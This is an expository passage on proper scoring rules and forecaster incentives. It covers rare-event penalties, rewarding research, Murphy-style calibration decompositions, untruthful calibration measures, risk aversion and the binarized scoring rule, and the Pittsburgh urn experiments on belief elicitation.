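Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, keeps a minimum weight at every threshold, so the rule stays strictly proper, and puts the remaining weight where users' thresholds may lie. In one example, the thresholds are spread evenly either below one half or above three quarters, and the designer does not know which. With a total weight of 2 and a minimum of 1, the best weights are 1.75 below one half, 3.5 above three quarters and 1 in between. Users' average decision loss is then at most 8/7 of the loss the score records, compared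 with up to twice the recorded loss under the Brier score.

But a better guarantee need not produce better forecasts. Sharma trained simple models on simulated data with several rules. When a model could fit the data, the logarithmic score led to the smallest worst-case decision loss. When it could not, Sharma's rule beat the logarithmic score but did no better than the Brier score.

Sharma also warns against multiplying the Brier score by a weight that depends on the report. Suppose a client doubles the penalty for reports below 0.1 because low probabilities matter most. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.09 expects a score of −0.164 if she reports 0.09 and −0.082 if she reports 0.1. She will report 0.1, so the client loses information in the range where the weight was supposed to improve it. The weight has to go into G″, and the payments then follow from the integrals.

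One family of rules weights each threshold t in proportion to t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1), where raising α shifts the emphasis to high thresholds and raising β shifts it to low ones. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses α = 2 and β = 4 to score AI agents' stated chances of completing a task. These values put the most weight at a threshold of 0.25 and keep the penalties bounded, but they would suit rare events badly because the weight falls to zero as t approaches 0.

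### Unlikely and grave events

An engineer might believe that a dam will fail this year with probability 0.001 but report 0.0001. The table compares this misreport with two others. Logarithmic scores use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat.

| Belief | Report | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |

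Reporting 0.0001 when you believe 0.001 understates the danger tenfold. The expected penalty for this is about 1/12,000 of the penalty for reporting 0.6 when you believe 0.5 under the Brier score, and about 1/15 under the logarithmic score. The curvature approximation puts the logarithmic penalty at only 0.0004, when it is actually about 0.0014, because G″ grows tenfold between 0.001 and 0.0001. The approximation is accurate only when the gap between report and belief is small compared with the belief.

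The client may have far more at stake than the engineer. Suppose that strengthening the dam costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $2 billion, so the work is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 0.0005. If the engineer believes the probability is 0.001 but reports 0.0001, the client doesn't strengthen the dam. That saves $1 million but leaves an expected loss of 0.001 × $2 billion, or $2 million, for a net expected cost of $1 million. If the client pays the engineer by a Brier score scaled up to a maximum of $1 million, the false report lowers her expected payment by 81 cents.

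Other rules with the same maximum payment make understating the danger more expensive. Putting all the weight on the threshold of 0.0005 raises the expected cost to $500, and a logarithmic score that accepts only reports from 0.0001 to 0.9999 raises it to about $150. No proper rule with this maximum can raise it above $1,000, because understating the danger lowers the engineer's payment only if the dam fails. She thinks the probability of failure is 0.001, and she would then lose at most $1 million.

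The Brier score is a poor choice when an event is unlikely and serious. The logarithmic score is better because its weight depends on ratios, so the thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.001 carry about as much weight as those from 0.001 to 0.01. When the true probability p is small, reporting a tenth of it worsens the expected score by about 1.4p under the logarithmic rule and 0.81p² under the Brier rule. But even the logarithmic penalty becomes tiny for very rare events. At one in a million, it is only 0.0000014 nats.

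The logarithmic score's penalties have no limit. An honest forecaster who gives an event a probability of one in a million loses 13.8 nats if it happens. A forecaster who reports zero for an event that then happens incurs an infinite penalty, which nobody can pay. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call an extremely improbable event impossible. He found that value judgment unacceptable. The judgment is easier to defend for dam failures than for most of the things people forecast.

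Capping the penalty is an unsafe remedy because it can reward false reports. Suppose the client announces that no forecaster will lose more than 5 nats. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.001 then expects a score of −0.0060 if she reports honestly and −0.0050 if she reports zero, so she reports zero. Restricting reports to a range, as in the dam example, keeps penalties finite and the rule proper, but the client then cannot distinguish between beliefs below the lowest permitted report.

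### Paying for research

So far the forecaster has already had her belief, but in practice she may have to spend time or money to form a good one. A proper rule does not guarantee that the reward will justify this effort. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an investor who pays an analyst to forecast whether a project will succeed. If the analyst gains less from being informed than the research costs, she will skip the research and honestly report what she already thought.

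Suppose she starts at 0.5, and research would move her belief to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Her expected payment is G at her final belief, so research is worth the average of G(0.4) and G(0.6), minus G(0.5). Under the Brier score, this is 0.01. If the payment ranges from $0 to $100, she will do the research only if it costs less than $1.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, asked which proper rule makes this gain as large as possible when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, the client could make the incentive as strong as desired by multiplying the payments. In their model the forecaster either does the research or does not, and the client knows how it might change her belief. For a yes/no event, the best G is a V with its corner at the belief she holds before the research. If that belief is m, the largest possible gain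 is

E[max(r − m, 0)] / max(m, 1 − m),

where r is her belief after the research and E is the average over what she might find.

For the analyst this is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so she would now do research that costs up to $10. The rule is the earlier one that pays only for being on the correct side of one half. It puts all the weight on the threshold of one half, where the research is most likely to change her decision. Weight on a threshold of 0.8 would give her no reason to do the research, because she would make the same choice after either result.

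Li and colleagues proved that if the best rule offers a gain of c, the Brier score may offer as little as c², as it does here. But to use the V-shaped rule, the client must know the forecaster's starting probability. No single rule can guarantee more than 32c² for every starting probability and every kind of research, so the Brier score's guarantee is within a factor of 32 of the best available to a client who doesn't know the starting probability.

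The V has another drawback. Because it is not strictly proper, the client pays for research but learns only which side of the corner the forecaster's probability is on. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes the rule strictly proper again, with almost no loss of incentive for effort. But a false report on the same side of the corner then costs the forecaster very little, so a client who needs the exact probability has to give up some of that incentive.

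Li and colleagues encountered the problem in their own teaching, where students grade each other's work and staff check the grades. When there are many grading criteria, the usual method is to score the student grader on each one and average the results. Suppose there are n criteria and careful reading reveals the correct mark on each with probability 1/n. With averaging, the reward for careful reading then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the grader can choose which criterion counts, the reward stays roughly the same however many there are, because a careful reader will often be sure of at least one mark.

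Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, let the forecaster choose how much research to do. She has to predict tomorrow's toss of a biased coin, and all biases are equally likely at first. Today she can toss the coin as often as she likes, at a cost of c per toss. After n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, one more toss raises her expected payment by about p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2n²). She stops when this falls below c, which happens after about

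n = √(p(1 − p)G″(p) / (2c))

tosses. Under the logarithmic score, p(1 − p)G″(p) is constant, so she tosses every coin about equally often. Under the Brier score, if tosses are cheap, a coin that lands heads once in a hundred gets only a fifth as many tosses as a fair one.

When c is small, her average error is proportional to c^(1/4) times the integral of (p(1 − p)/G″(p))^(1/4) over all p. Neyman and colleagues call this integral the incentivization index, and lower is better. They scaled the rules so that a perfectly informed forecaster earns the same on average under each one and a forecaster who never tosses earns nothing. The best possible rule has an index of 0.253, compared with 0.260 for the logarithmic score, 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.296 for the spherical score. The Brier score's errors are therefore about 10% larger than the best rule's, a far smaller difference than in the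 single-choice problem. Halving the error by raising the payment requires paying sixteen times as much.

The ranking changes if large errors matter much more than small ones. When Neyman and colleagues measured error by its sixteenth power, the Brier score was almost exactly optimal and beat the logarithmic score. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) looked for the bounded rule with the best worst-case reward for learning more, and they also found that no rule is best in every setting. The quadratic rule was optimal in a general setting with large samples, and the logarithmic rule was optimal in one that resembles the coin. Liu and Saona's survey of later work includes a 2026 paper by Wu on forecasts of a continuous quantity. In Wu's setting, the best rule pays the whole budget if the report is close enough to the outcome and nothing otherwise.

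Research on rare events remains hard to reward under any bounded rule. Suppose the engineer starts with a probability of 0.001, and an inspection of the dam would raise it to 0.01 with probability 1/11 or lower it to 0.0001 with probability 10/11. With a maximum payment of $1 million, the inspection is worth $8.10 to her under the Brier score and $819 under the best rule in Li and colleagues' model.

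## Are honest reports also calibrated?

Honest reports are not always calibrated. An honest forecaster expects hers to be, but they may not be if her beliefs are wrong. Someone who reports the average frequency of rain every day is calibrated even if they know nothing else about the weather.

Suppose a proper score rates three such forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. Ana always forecasts a 0.5 chance of rain. Ben forecasts 0.8 on half of the days and 0.2 on the rest, and it rains on 80% and 20% of those days, respectively. Cleo distinguishes the same two kinds of day but is overconfident, and her honest forecasts are 0.9 and 0.1.

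| Forecaster | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The loss equals the calibration term minus resolution plus uncertainty. The calibration term is the average squared gap, over all days, between the day's report and the frequency of rain on days with that same report. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and the base rate, which is the frequency of rain on all days. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and the forecaster cannot change it.

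The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973, and Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter derivation than his. Replacing each of Cleo's reports with the frequency of rain on the days she gave it changes 0.9 to 0.8 and lowers her loss from 0.17 to 0.16. This drop of 0.01 is the calibration term. Always reporting the base rate would give a loss of 0.25, which is the uncertainty. The corrected reports have a loss 0.09 lower than that, and this difference is the resolution.

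### The same split for every proper rule

The convex function G gives the general version. Take the days on which a forecaster reports q, and suppose that it rains on a share f of them. Her average score on those days equals the expected score of someone who believes f and reports q, which is G(f) − D(f, q). If b is the base rate, the definition of the Bregman divergence also gives

G(f) = G(b) + G′(b)(f − b) + D(f, b).

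Averaged over all days, f equals b, so the middle term disappears. This leaves

average score = G(b) + average of D(f, b) − average of D(f, q).

The last two terms are resolution and calibration, and −G(b) is the uncertainty. DeGroot and Fienberg derived a similar result for yes/no events in the early 1980s. Bröcker extended it to any finite number of outcomes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). Under the logarithmic score, Cleo has an uncertainty of 0.693, a resolution of 0.193 and a calibration term of 0.044, for a loss of 0.545. Ben's loss is 0.500.

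Resolution measures how well the reports separate wet days from dry ones, even if the numbers are wrong. Someone who said 0.2 whenever Ben said 0.8, and 0.8 whenever he said 0.2, would have the same resolution as Ben but a calibration term of 0.36 and a Brier loss of 0.52. A client who noticed could swap the two numbers back. As Zhu and Ebert note in a guide to checking weather forecasts, statistical correction can repair calibration but not resolution. Cleo's reports are therefore more useful than Ana's, although only Ana's are calibrated.

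Bröcker also shows that if one forecaster could imitate another's reports by adding random noise to her own, she has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper rule. If neither could imitate the other, their ranking by resolution may depend on the rule.

Calibration still matters to a client who takes reports at face value. Someone who acts when the probability of rain is above 0.85 will act on Cleo's 0.9, though it rains on only 80% of those days. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) considers the scoring rule derived from the client's own decision. Its calibration term is exactly the client's regret, the amount the client would have gained by switching, for each report, to the action that turned out best over the days with that report. The paper also proves that if a forecaster's calibration term tends to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper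 rule.

Real forecasters may never give the same number twice. Each group then contains one day, its frequency of rain is 0 or 1, and the calibration term equals the whole Brier loss. The usual remedy is to put nearby reports into bins, but the three parts then generally don't add up to the original score. Siegert explains that they add up instead to the score of a forecaster who reports each bin's average. The choice of groups causes a worse problem when a client pays for calibration.

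### A calibrated record without any knowledge

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It is the average absolute gap between a report and the frequency of the event when the forecaster gives that report, weighted by how often she gives it. Ana and Ben each have an error of 0, and Cleo's is 0.1. A client who paid for a low error would pay Ana as much as Ben and more than Cleo, although Ana says nothing about any particular day.

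Ana still needs to know the base rate. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. It treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which may choose the weather to make her miscalibrated. The forecaster has to randomize her reports. If she doesn't, Nature can make the day dry whenever she reports at least 0.5 and wet whenever she reports less, so every report is wrong by at least one half (Kleinberg, Leme and colleagues, 2023, *U-Calibration*).

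If the forecaster draws her report at random, and Nature must choose the weather before seeing the draw, she can bring her expected calibration error as close to zero as she likes over a long enough record, whatever Nature does. If Nature had to announce its strategy in advance, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and report it, rounded to the nearest point on a grid. Only rounding and luck would then spoil her calibration. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, knowing the opponent's strategy in advance brings no advantage in a finite game with random strategies, so she has a random strategy that does as well without the announcement.

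The argument also suggests how long this takes. Over T days, a grid with spacing s gives a total rounding error of about sT. Luck adds about √(T/s), because there are 1/s groups of roughly sT days, each off by about √(sT). The two errors balance when s is T^(−1/3), for a total of about T^(2/3). The average error per day is then about T^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many days. Foster and Vohra's bound of T^(2/3) was the best known until Dagan and colleagues recently proved that a smaller exponent is possible, without giving a specific value. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) addresses how much smaller it can be. Qiao and Valiant had shown in 2021 that no forecaster can guarantee a total error of √T.

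Foster and Hart (2023) wrote that the 1998 result casts some doubt on calibration as a test of forecasters. In one of their examples, it rains every other day. One forecaster predicts each day correctly with certainty, and another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier losses are 0 and 0.25. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) works out how much an adviser who knows nothing can gain from a receiver who relies on a calibration test, and compares this with an informed adviser's possible gain.

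Foster and Hart therefore proposed a harder test, "calibeating", in which the challenger has to match the loss another forecaster would have had after perfect recalibration. One simple method is to wait for Cleo's report and then announce how often it has rained so far on days when she gave that report. In the long run this lowers the loss to 0.16, but the challenger depends on Cleo's ability to distinguish days with different chances of rain.

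### Why expected calibration error rewards dishonesty

Even a forecaster who knows every true probability may get a lower expected calibration error by lying. The following example adds numbers to one from Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. A doctor assesses 10,000 patients whose risks are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and knows each risk exactly. If the doctor reports honestly, no two reports are the same, so each group contains one patient and the expected calibration error is about 0.48. Telling every patient 0.5 cuts the error to about 0.004. Even telling everyone 0.51, which is not calibrated, gives only about 0.01. Honest reporting does better under the Brier score, with a loss of 0.241 against 0.250 for a constant 0.5.

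Bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that with n forecasts in m bins, an honest forecaster's error can be of order √(m/n), while always reporting the base rate gives an error of order √(1/n). With 100 bins, the honest forecaster's error is roughly ten times as large. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in the other measures then in use. Replacing every report with the average report never raised the error, whatever the outcomes, and often lowered it.

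A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next report can also hide calibration error caused by chance. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a repeating three-day series in which the first day has a 50% chance of rain, the second is certain to be dry, and the third is certain to be wet. The honest reports are 0.5, 0 and 1. By chance, it will usually rain on slightly more or less than half of the days given a 0.5, so the honest record shows some error.

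A dishonest forecaster can bring the calibration error to exactly zero. After reporting 0.5 on the first day, she reports 0.5 again on the dry day if the first day was wet, or on the wet day if it was dry. Each set of three days then has two reports of 0.5, only one of them followed by rain. This raises her Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.50 for every three days, so a client who pays by a proper rule gives her no reason to do it.

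### The search for a truthful measure

Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster minimises her expected error by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier loss is truthful, but so is a measure that is always zero. A useful measure must also be complete, meaning that the error of a calibrated forecaster shrinks to zero as the record grows, and sound, meaning that the error of a miscalibrated one does not. The Brier loss is not complete, because Ben is perfectly calibrated and his loss stays at 0.16 however long he forecasts.

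Their own measure starts from the smooth calibration error, which treats nearby reports as similar instead of dividing them into sharp groups. They drop each day from the record with probability one half, calculate the smooth error of the remaining days, and average over all the ways of dropping days. In the three-day example, the forecaster can no longer count on both reports of 0.5 staying in the record, so she gains much less from the second one. The measure is complete and sound, and an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest error anyone could achieve. Lying may still reduce her expected error, but by no more than that constant factor.

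Hartline and colleagues achieved exact truthfulness in an easier setting, where the forecaster makes all T reports before she learns any outcome and the outcomes are independent. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, their measure divides the reports into those below it and those above it. In each group it adds up the differences between report and outcome and squares the total. It adds the two squares, divides by T², and averages the result over all cut-offs.

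The usual binned squared error sums the differences between outcomes and reports in each group, squares the sum, and divides by the group's size, so a forecaster can reduce the effect of luck by changing the groups. Without that division, luck contributes the sum of p(1 − p) over each group's members, because the variances of independent outcomes add up, and its total contribution is the same however she groups the reports. Misreporting then cannot lower her expected error, because it can only add bias, which honest reports don't have.

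The independence matters. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win an election, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Honest reports have an expected error of 0.024 on this measure, but a forecaster who gives both candidates 0.5 has an error of zero whoever wins.

The measure also rewards knowledge very weakly. A forecaster who already knows all the cases in the batch does as well by reporting their average probability for every case as by reporting honestly. Honesty is strictly better only if she must choose a method before the cases are drawn at random. Even then, Ana's expected error over T forecasts is 0.25/T and Ben's is 0.16/T, so the difference shrinks as the record grows. Cleo's is about 0.004 + 0.166/T, so she ranks below Ana once there are more than 21 forecasts.

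Lu and colleagues extended the approach to events with more than two outcomes and tested it on image classifiers. Changing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 reversed the relationship between calibration and predictive quality under the usual error, but not under their truthful errors. They also proved that when two forecasters are both calibrated, a truthful measure of this kind never gives the more informative one a larger expected error.

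Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that, for forecasts made one after another, no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful, even when the outcomes are independent. Dewasurendra independently reached related results. To see why, suppose there is a 50% chance of rain on each of ten days, and rain is certain on the ten days after that. With probability 1/1,024, the first ten days are all dry. An honest forecaster then looks poorly calibrated, because she reported 0.5 ten times and it never rained. If she keeps reporting 0.5 on the ten wet days, it will have rained after exactly half of her reports of 0.5. She therefore gains by planning to lie if the first ten days are all dry and to be honest otherwise.

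This example assumes that the measure ignores the order of the days. For the general case, Gokul and colleagues change a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one by altering one forecast at a time. Since the measure must eventually give the second record a higher expected error, the error must rise at some step. They then construct a series of events in which the forecaster can avoid that rise by lying.

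The unavoidable gain from misreporting may be tiny, because it can depend on a rare run of luck. Gokul and colleagues constructed calibration measures that are very nearly truthful. One version takes the smooth calibration error over T forecasts, subtracts T^(−1/4), sets any negative result to zero, and adds T^(−1/4) times the average Brier loss. As T grows, the ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest possible expected error approaches 1 faster than any negative power of T.

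Because of the subtraction, the measure misses any miscalibration smaller than T^(−1/4), where T is the number of forecasts. For 10,000 forecasts, this threshold is 0.1, and Cleo's smooth calibration error is only about 0.04. The measure is then almost certain to be a tenth of each forecaster's Brier loss: about 0.025 for Ana, 0.016 for Ben and 0.017 for Cleo. For a million forecasts, the threshold is about 0.032, and the measure is roughly 0.008 for Ana, 0.005 for Ben and 0.014 for Cleo. Ana now scores better than Cleo, even though Ana's reports still don't distinguish one day from another. A client who wants informative forecasts would do better to pay by the Brier score itself and use the calibration term to correct Cleo's numbers.

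## Do people report honestly when they are paid by a proper rule?

People often misreport their beliefs even when they are paid by a proper rule. Such a rule makes honesty the best choice for a forecaster who wants the highest expected payment, but some people prefer a safer payment even if they expect to earn less. Theorists can predict how these people will distort their reports and have proposed several remedies. The most popular remedy should work for any attitude to risk, but in one set of experiments people misreported more often when they could see exactly how it determined their payment.

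### How risk aversion changes the report

Suppose a client pays 1 − (q − y)² to a forecaster who believes the event has probability 0.8. Her utility function, which gives the value she places on a payment, is the square root of the payment. The square root rises more slowly as payments grow, so she is risk-averse and would rather have 0.5 for certain than an even chance of 0 or 1.

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment | Expected utility |
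|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.840 | 0.904 |
| 0.737 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.836 | 0.907 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.866 |

Her best report is about 0.74. Compared with reporting honestly, it lowers her expected payment by 0.004 and raises her payment in the bad case by 0.10.

The same reasoning works for any smooth, strictly proper rule. Raising the report slightly adds to the payment if the event happens, at the rate (1 − q)G″(q), and takes away from it if the event does not, at the rate qG″(q). The forecaster weighs each change by u′, the value to her of a little more money in that case. At her best report the two sides balance and G″ cancels, leaving

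q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S(q, 1)) / u′(S(q, 0)).

Extra money is worth less to a risk-averse person the more she has. If she reports a probability above one half, she earns more under the Brier score when the event happens than when it doesn't, so the last fraction is below 1 and she reports lower odds than she believes. In the example the fraction is 0.70, so she believes the odds are 4 to 1 but reports 2.8 to 1.

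Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) proved in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* that risk-averse forecasters shade their reports towards one half under any smooth, strictly proper rule that treats an event and its opposite alike. The more risk-averse they are, the more they shade. Whether changing the payments helps depends on the change and on the forecaster's utility function. With square-root utility, multiplying every payment by ten makes no difference, while adding 10 to every payment raises the report to about 0.796 but costs the client 10 per forecast. With exponential utility, −e^(−θz) for a payment z, a fixed bonus has no effect. Smaller payments reduce the shading, but they also give the forecaster less reason to think carefully.

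Reports about more than two outcomes can mislead a client more seriously. Suppose an analyst reports probabilities in proportion to the square roots of her beliefs, which is the best policy under the logarithmic score for one level of exponential utility. A project may earn nothing, $1 million or $10 million, and she first believes these outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. She reports the same numbers, which imply average earnings of $5 million. Good news then leads her to move a probability of 0.1 from earning nothing to earning $1 million, which raises the average under her own beliefs to $5.1 million. But she reports about 0.38, 0.19 and 0.43, which imply an average of only $4.5 million, so the client thinks the project has become worse. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller proved that such reversals are possible whenever there are more than two outcomes. They cannot happen with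 a yes/no event, because a higher belief still leads to a higher report.

A forecaster who makes hundreds of forecasts and cares only about her total earnings should worry less about risk, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. Experiments suggest that people do not always reason this way.

### Changing the payments

If the client knows the forecaster's utility function, they can cancel it out by applying its inverse to every payment in a proper rule, as Fang and colleagues observed in 2010. The inverse of a square root is a square, so the client in the example pays (1 − (q − y)²)². For an honest report of 0.8, the forecaster receives 0.92 if the event happens and 0.13 if it does not. She values these payments at 0.96 and 0.36, the amounts in the original rule, so she maximizes her expected utility by reporting honestly.

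This remedy can distort reports if the client misjudges the forecaster's attitude to risk. Under the squared payments, a risk-neutral forecaster with belief p does best to report 3p − 1, or the nearer of 0 and 1 if that falls outside the range. With a belief of 0.8, she would report 1.

Liu and Saona found all the proper rules for a forecaster with exponential utility when the client knows her risk aversion, θ. They replace each payment s with e^(−θs), which is her utility with the sign reversed. A rule is proper for her exactly when these transformed payments come from the tangents to a positive concave curve. This is the tangent construction for convex curves turned upside down, and it becomes the ordinary construction as θ approaches zero. They also looked for the bounded rule that gives her the strongest reason to do costly research on a yes/no question. The best curve is an upside-down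 V with its peak at her starting belief, whereas Li and colleagues had found a V with its corner there for a risk-neutral forecaster. The payments depend only on θ and her starting belief.

A client who does not know θ can learn very little in this way. Liu and Saona proved that a rule that is proper for every θ must be either a flat fee or a version of the earlier rule that pays more for being on the correct side of one half. The only other freedom is in how the rule treats reports of complete certainty. To get an exact probability from her, the client has to add randomness to the payment.

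### Correcting the reports afterwards

Another approach is to measure how each person misreports and then undo it. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, tried this with 21 subjects. The subjects first watched series of 20 coin tosses, stated the probability that the coin was a false one that tended to repeat its last result, and were paid by a quadratic rule. Each subject then chose nine times from the same 21 gambles, which were the pairs of payments that the rule attaches to reports of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. This time the subjects knew the probabilities, which ranged from 10% to 90%.

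When the known probability is 80%, a risk-neutral subject should choose the gamble that pays 9,600 points if the likely result occurs and 3,600 if it does not. If she instead chooses 9,100 and 5,100, the payments for a report of 70%, this suggests that she reports 70% when she believes 80%. The experimenters would then read her report of 70% for a coin as a belief of 80%. For reports between those she chose, they interpolated linearly. One subject's reports were too high, averaging 62.5% when the probability was 60% and 77.5% when it was 70%, so the experimenters read that subject's report of 70% as a belief of 65%.

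The method works whatever the reason for misreporting, so it corrects for both risk aversion and probability weighting, which means treating some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. It requires a person's reports to rise with the probabilities she believes. If she reports 50% for every probability from 40% to 60%, nobody can tell from that report which of these she believes. Sonnemans and Offerman took the middle of such ranges, and dropped three subjects whose reports sometimes fell as the probability rose. The corrections for the others were small, with 79% of the corrected beliefs within five percentage points of the report. This is some evidence that risk aversion matters less in the laboratory than theory suggests, though it comes from only 18 people.

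*A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) extended the correction to modern theories of risk and ambiguity that do not assume people maximise expected utility, and showed in an experiment that it was feasible. The correction's main drawback is the time it takes, because each forecaster has to answer the extra questions before the client can interpret that forecaster's reports.

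### Paying in chances of a prize

The remedy economists now use most is to fix the prize and let the score determine the chance of winning it. The forecaster reports q. Once the outcome y is known, the client computes the squared error (q − y)² and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins the prize if the error is smaller than the number, and otherwise gets nothing.

Her chance of winning is therefore 1 − (q − y)². A report of 0.8 gives her a 96% chance if the event happens and a 36% chance if it does not. The chance is the Brier score plus 1, so on average it is highest when she reports honestly. Her expected utility is

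u(0) + (chance of winning) × [u(prize) − u(0)].

The bracket is positive because she would rather have the prize than nothing. So whatever the shape of u, she wants the greatest chance of winning, which she gets by reporting honestly. Risk aversion affects how someone values amounts between the best and the worst, and this scheme never pays such an amount. She does not have to maximise expected utility, as long as she prefers a higher overall chance of the prize to a lower one. The prize must also be worth the same to her whether or not the event happens, which it may not be if the date the client pays depends on the outcome.

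Hossain and Okui named this scheme in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), and in their experiments it brought reports closer to the true probabilities than the quadratic rule did. Sandroni and Shmaya state the more general principle that, when there are two possible rewards, a proper score can set the probability of winning the larger one. McKelvey and Page had already used lottery tickets as payment in 1990, according to Sonnemans and Offerman, who also mention a 1999 study by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink suggesting that such tickets do not make people behave as if they were risk-neutral.

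### The Pittsburgh urn experiments

Researchers usually can't tell whether a report is honest, because only the forecaster knows what they believe. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by telling people the probability they were supposed to report. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn. The computer picked one at random, and the screen showed the chance that it was the red one, which was 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in 10. The students then used a slider to report the chance of red, and the binarized rule gave them a chance to win $8.

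Danz and colleagues told everyone that the most accurate guess would give the best chance of winning, and varied only what else people knew about the incentives. About 60 students took part in each version:

- **Full information:** the screen showed the chance of winning for each urn as the student moved the slider, and the students learned after each round what chance they had earned.
- **Calculator:** the students had the same information and a tool that combined the two chances into one overall chance of winning for any belief and report.
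- **No numbers:** the students knew about the prize and that accuracy was best, but not how their report affected their chance of winning.
- **Description:** the students also read a short account of how the rule worked, without any figures for the chances of winning.

Danz and colleagues call a report false if it differs from the stated chance. The table shows the percentage of reports that were false. The last two columns split the false reports for chances other than one half, excluding the few on the wrong side of one half.

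| Version | All | Chance of one half | Other chances | Towards one half | Towards nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| No numbers | 21.7 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Description | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |

With full information, people misreported about twice as often as they did with no numbers. Only 15% of them reported the stated chance in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who saw no numbers. The average false report was off by 17 percentage points, so the errors were not small slips of the slider.

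The evidence that people misreported more is stronger than the evidence about the direction in which they misreported. Within the full-information group, the difference between 28.3% and 17.2% narrowly misses significance at the 5% level (p = 0.058). The comparison with the no-numbers group is more convincing. Reports that moved towards one half were almost five times as common with full information, while the frequency of reports that moved towards the nearer extreme did not differ significantly.

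In a further version, the students started with no numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. The share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two. This confirms that information about the incentives makes people misreport. Danz and colleagues also take it as confirmation that the information biases reports towards the centre, but it offers little support for that. In the last two rounds, 27.5% of reports for chances other than one half were moved towards the nearer extreme, and only 8.7% towards one half.

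People rarely know the right answer in advance, but the pattern also appeared when they had to work it out. After the first guess, the students saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and revised their estimates. When the draws did not settle which urn it was, students with full information said exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those with no numbers.

Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund on gender and competition. When participants saw no numbers, men rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well, much as in the original. When participants saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer significant. A researcher who had only the data from participants who saw the numbers would have concluded that men and women were equally confident. But each group had only about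 70 people, and the difference between the two gaps is about 1.4 standard errors, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and reproduced the main findings, including the bias towards the centre, which also appeared under different methods of analysis. This supports the original statistics, but because the data were the same, it does not show whether other people would behave in the same way.

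### Why the numbers lead people astray

Risk aversion is the traditional explanation for reports that are too close to one half. It should not matter under the binarized rule, and Danz and colleagues found that students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. They also tested the ordinary quadratic rule online, where 39.2% of reports were false with information on the incentives and 25.6% without it. Risk attitudes did not predict misreporting there either, although in theory they should.

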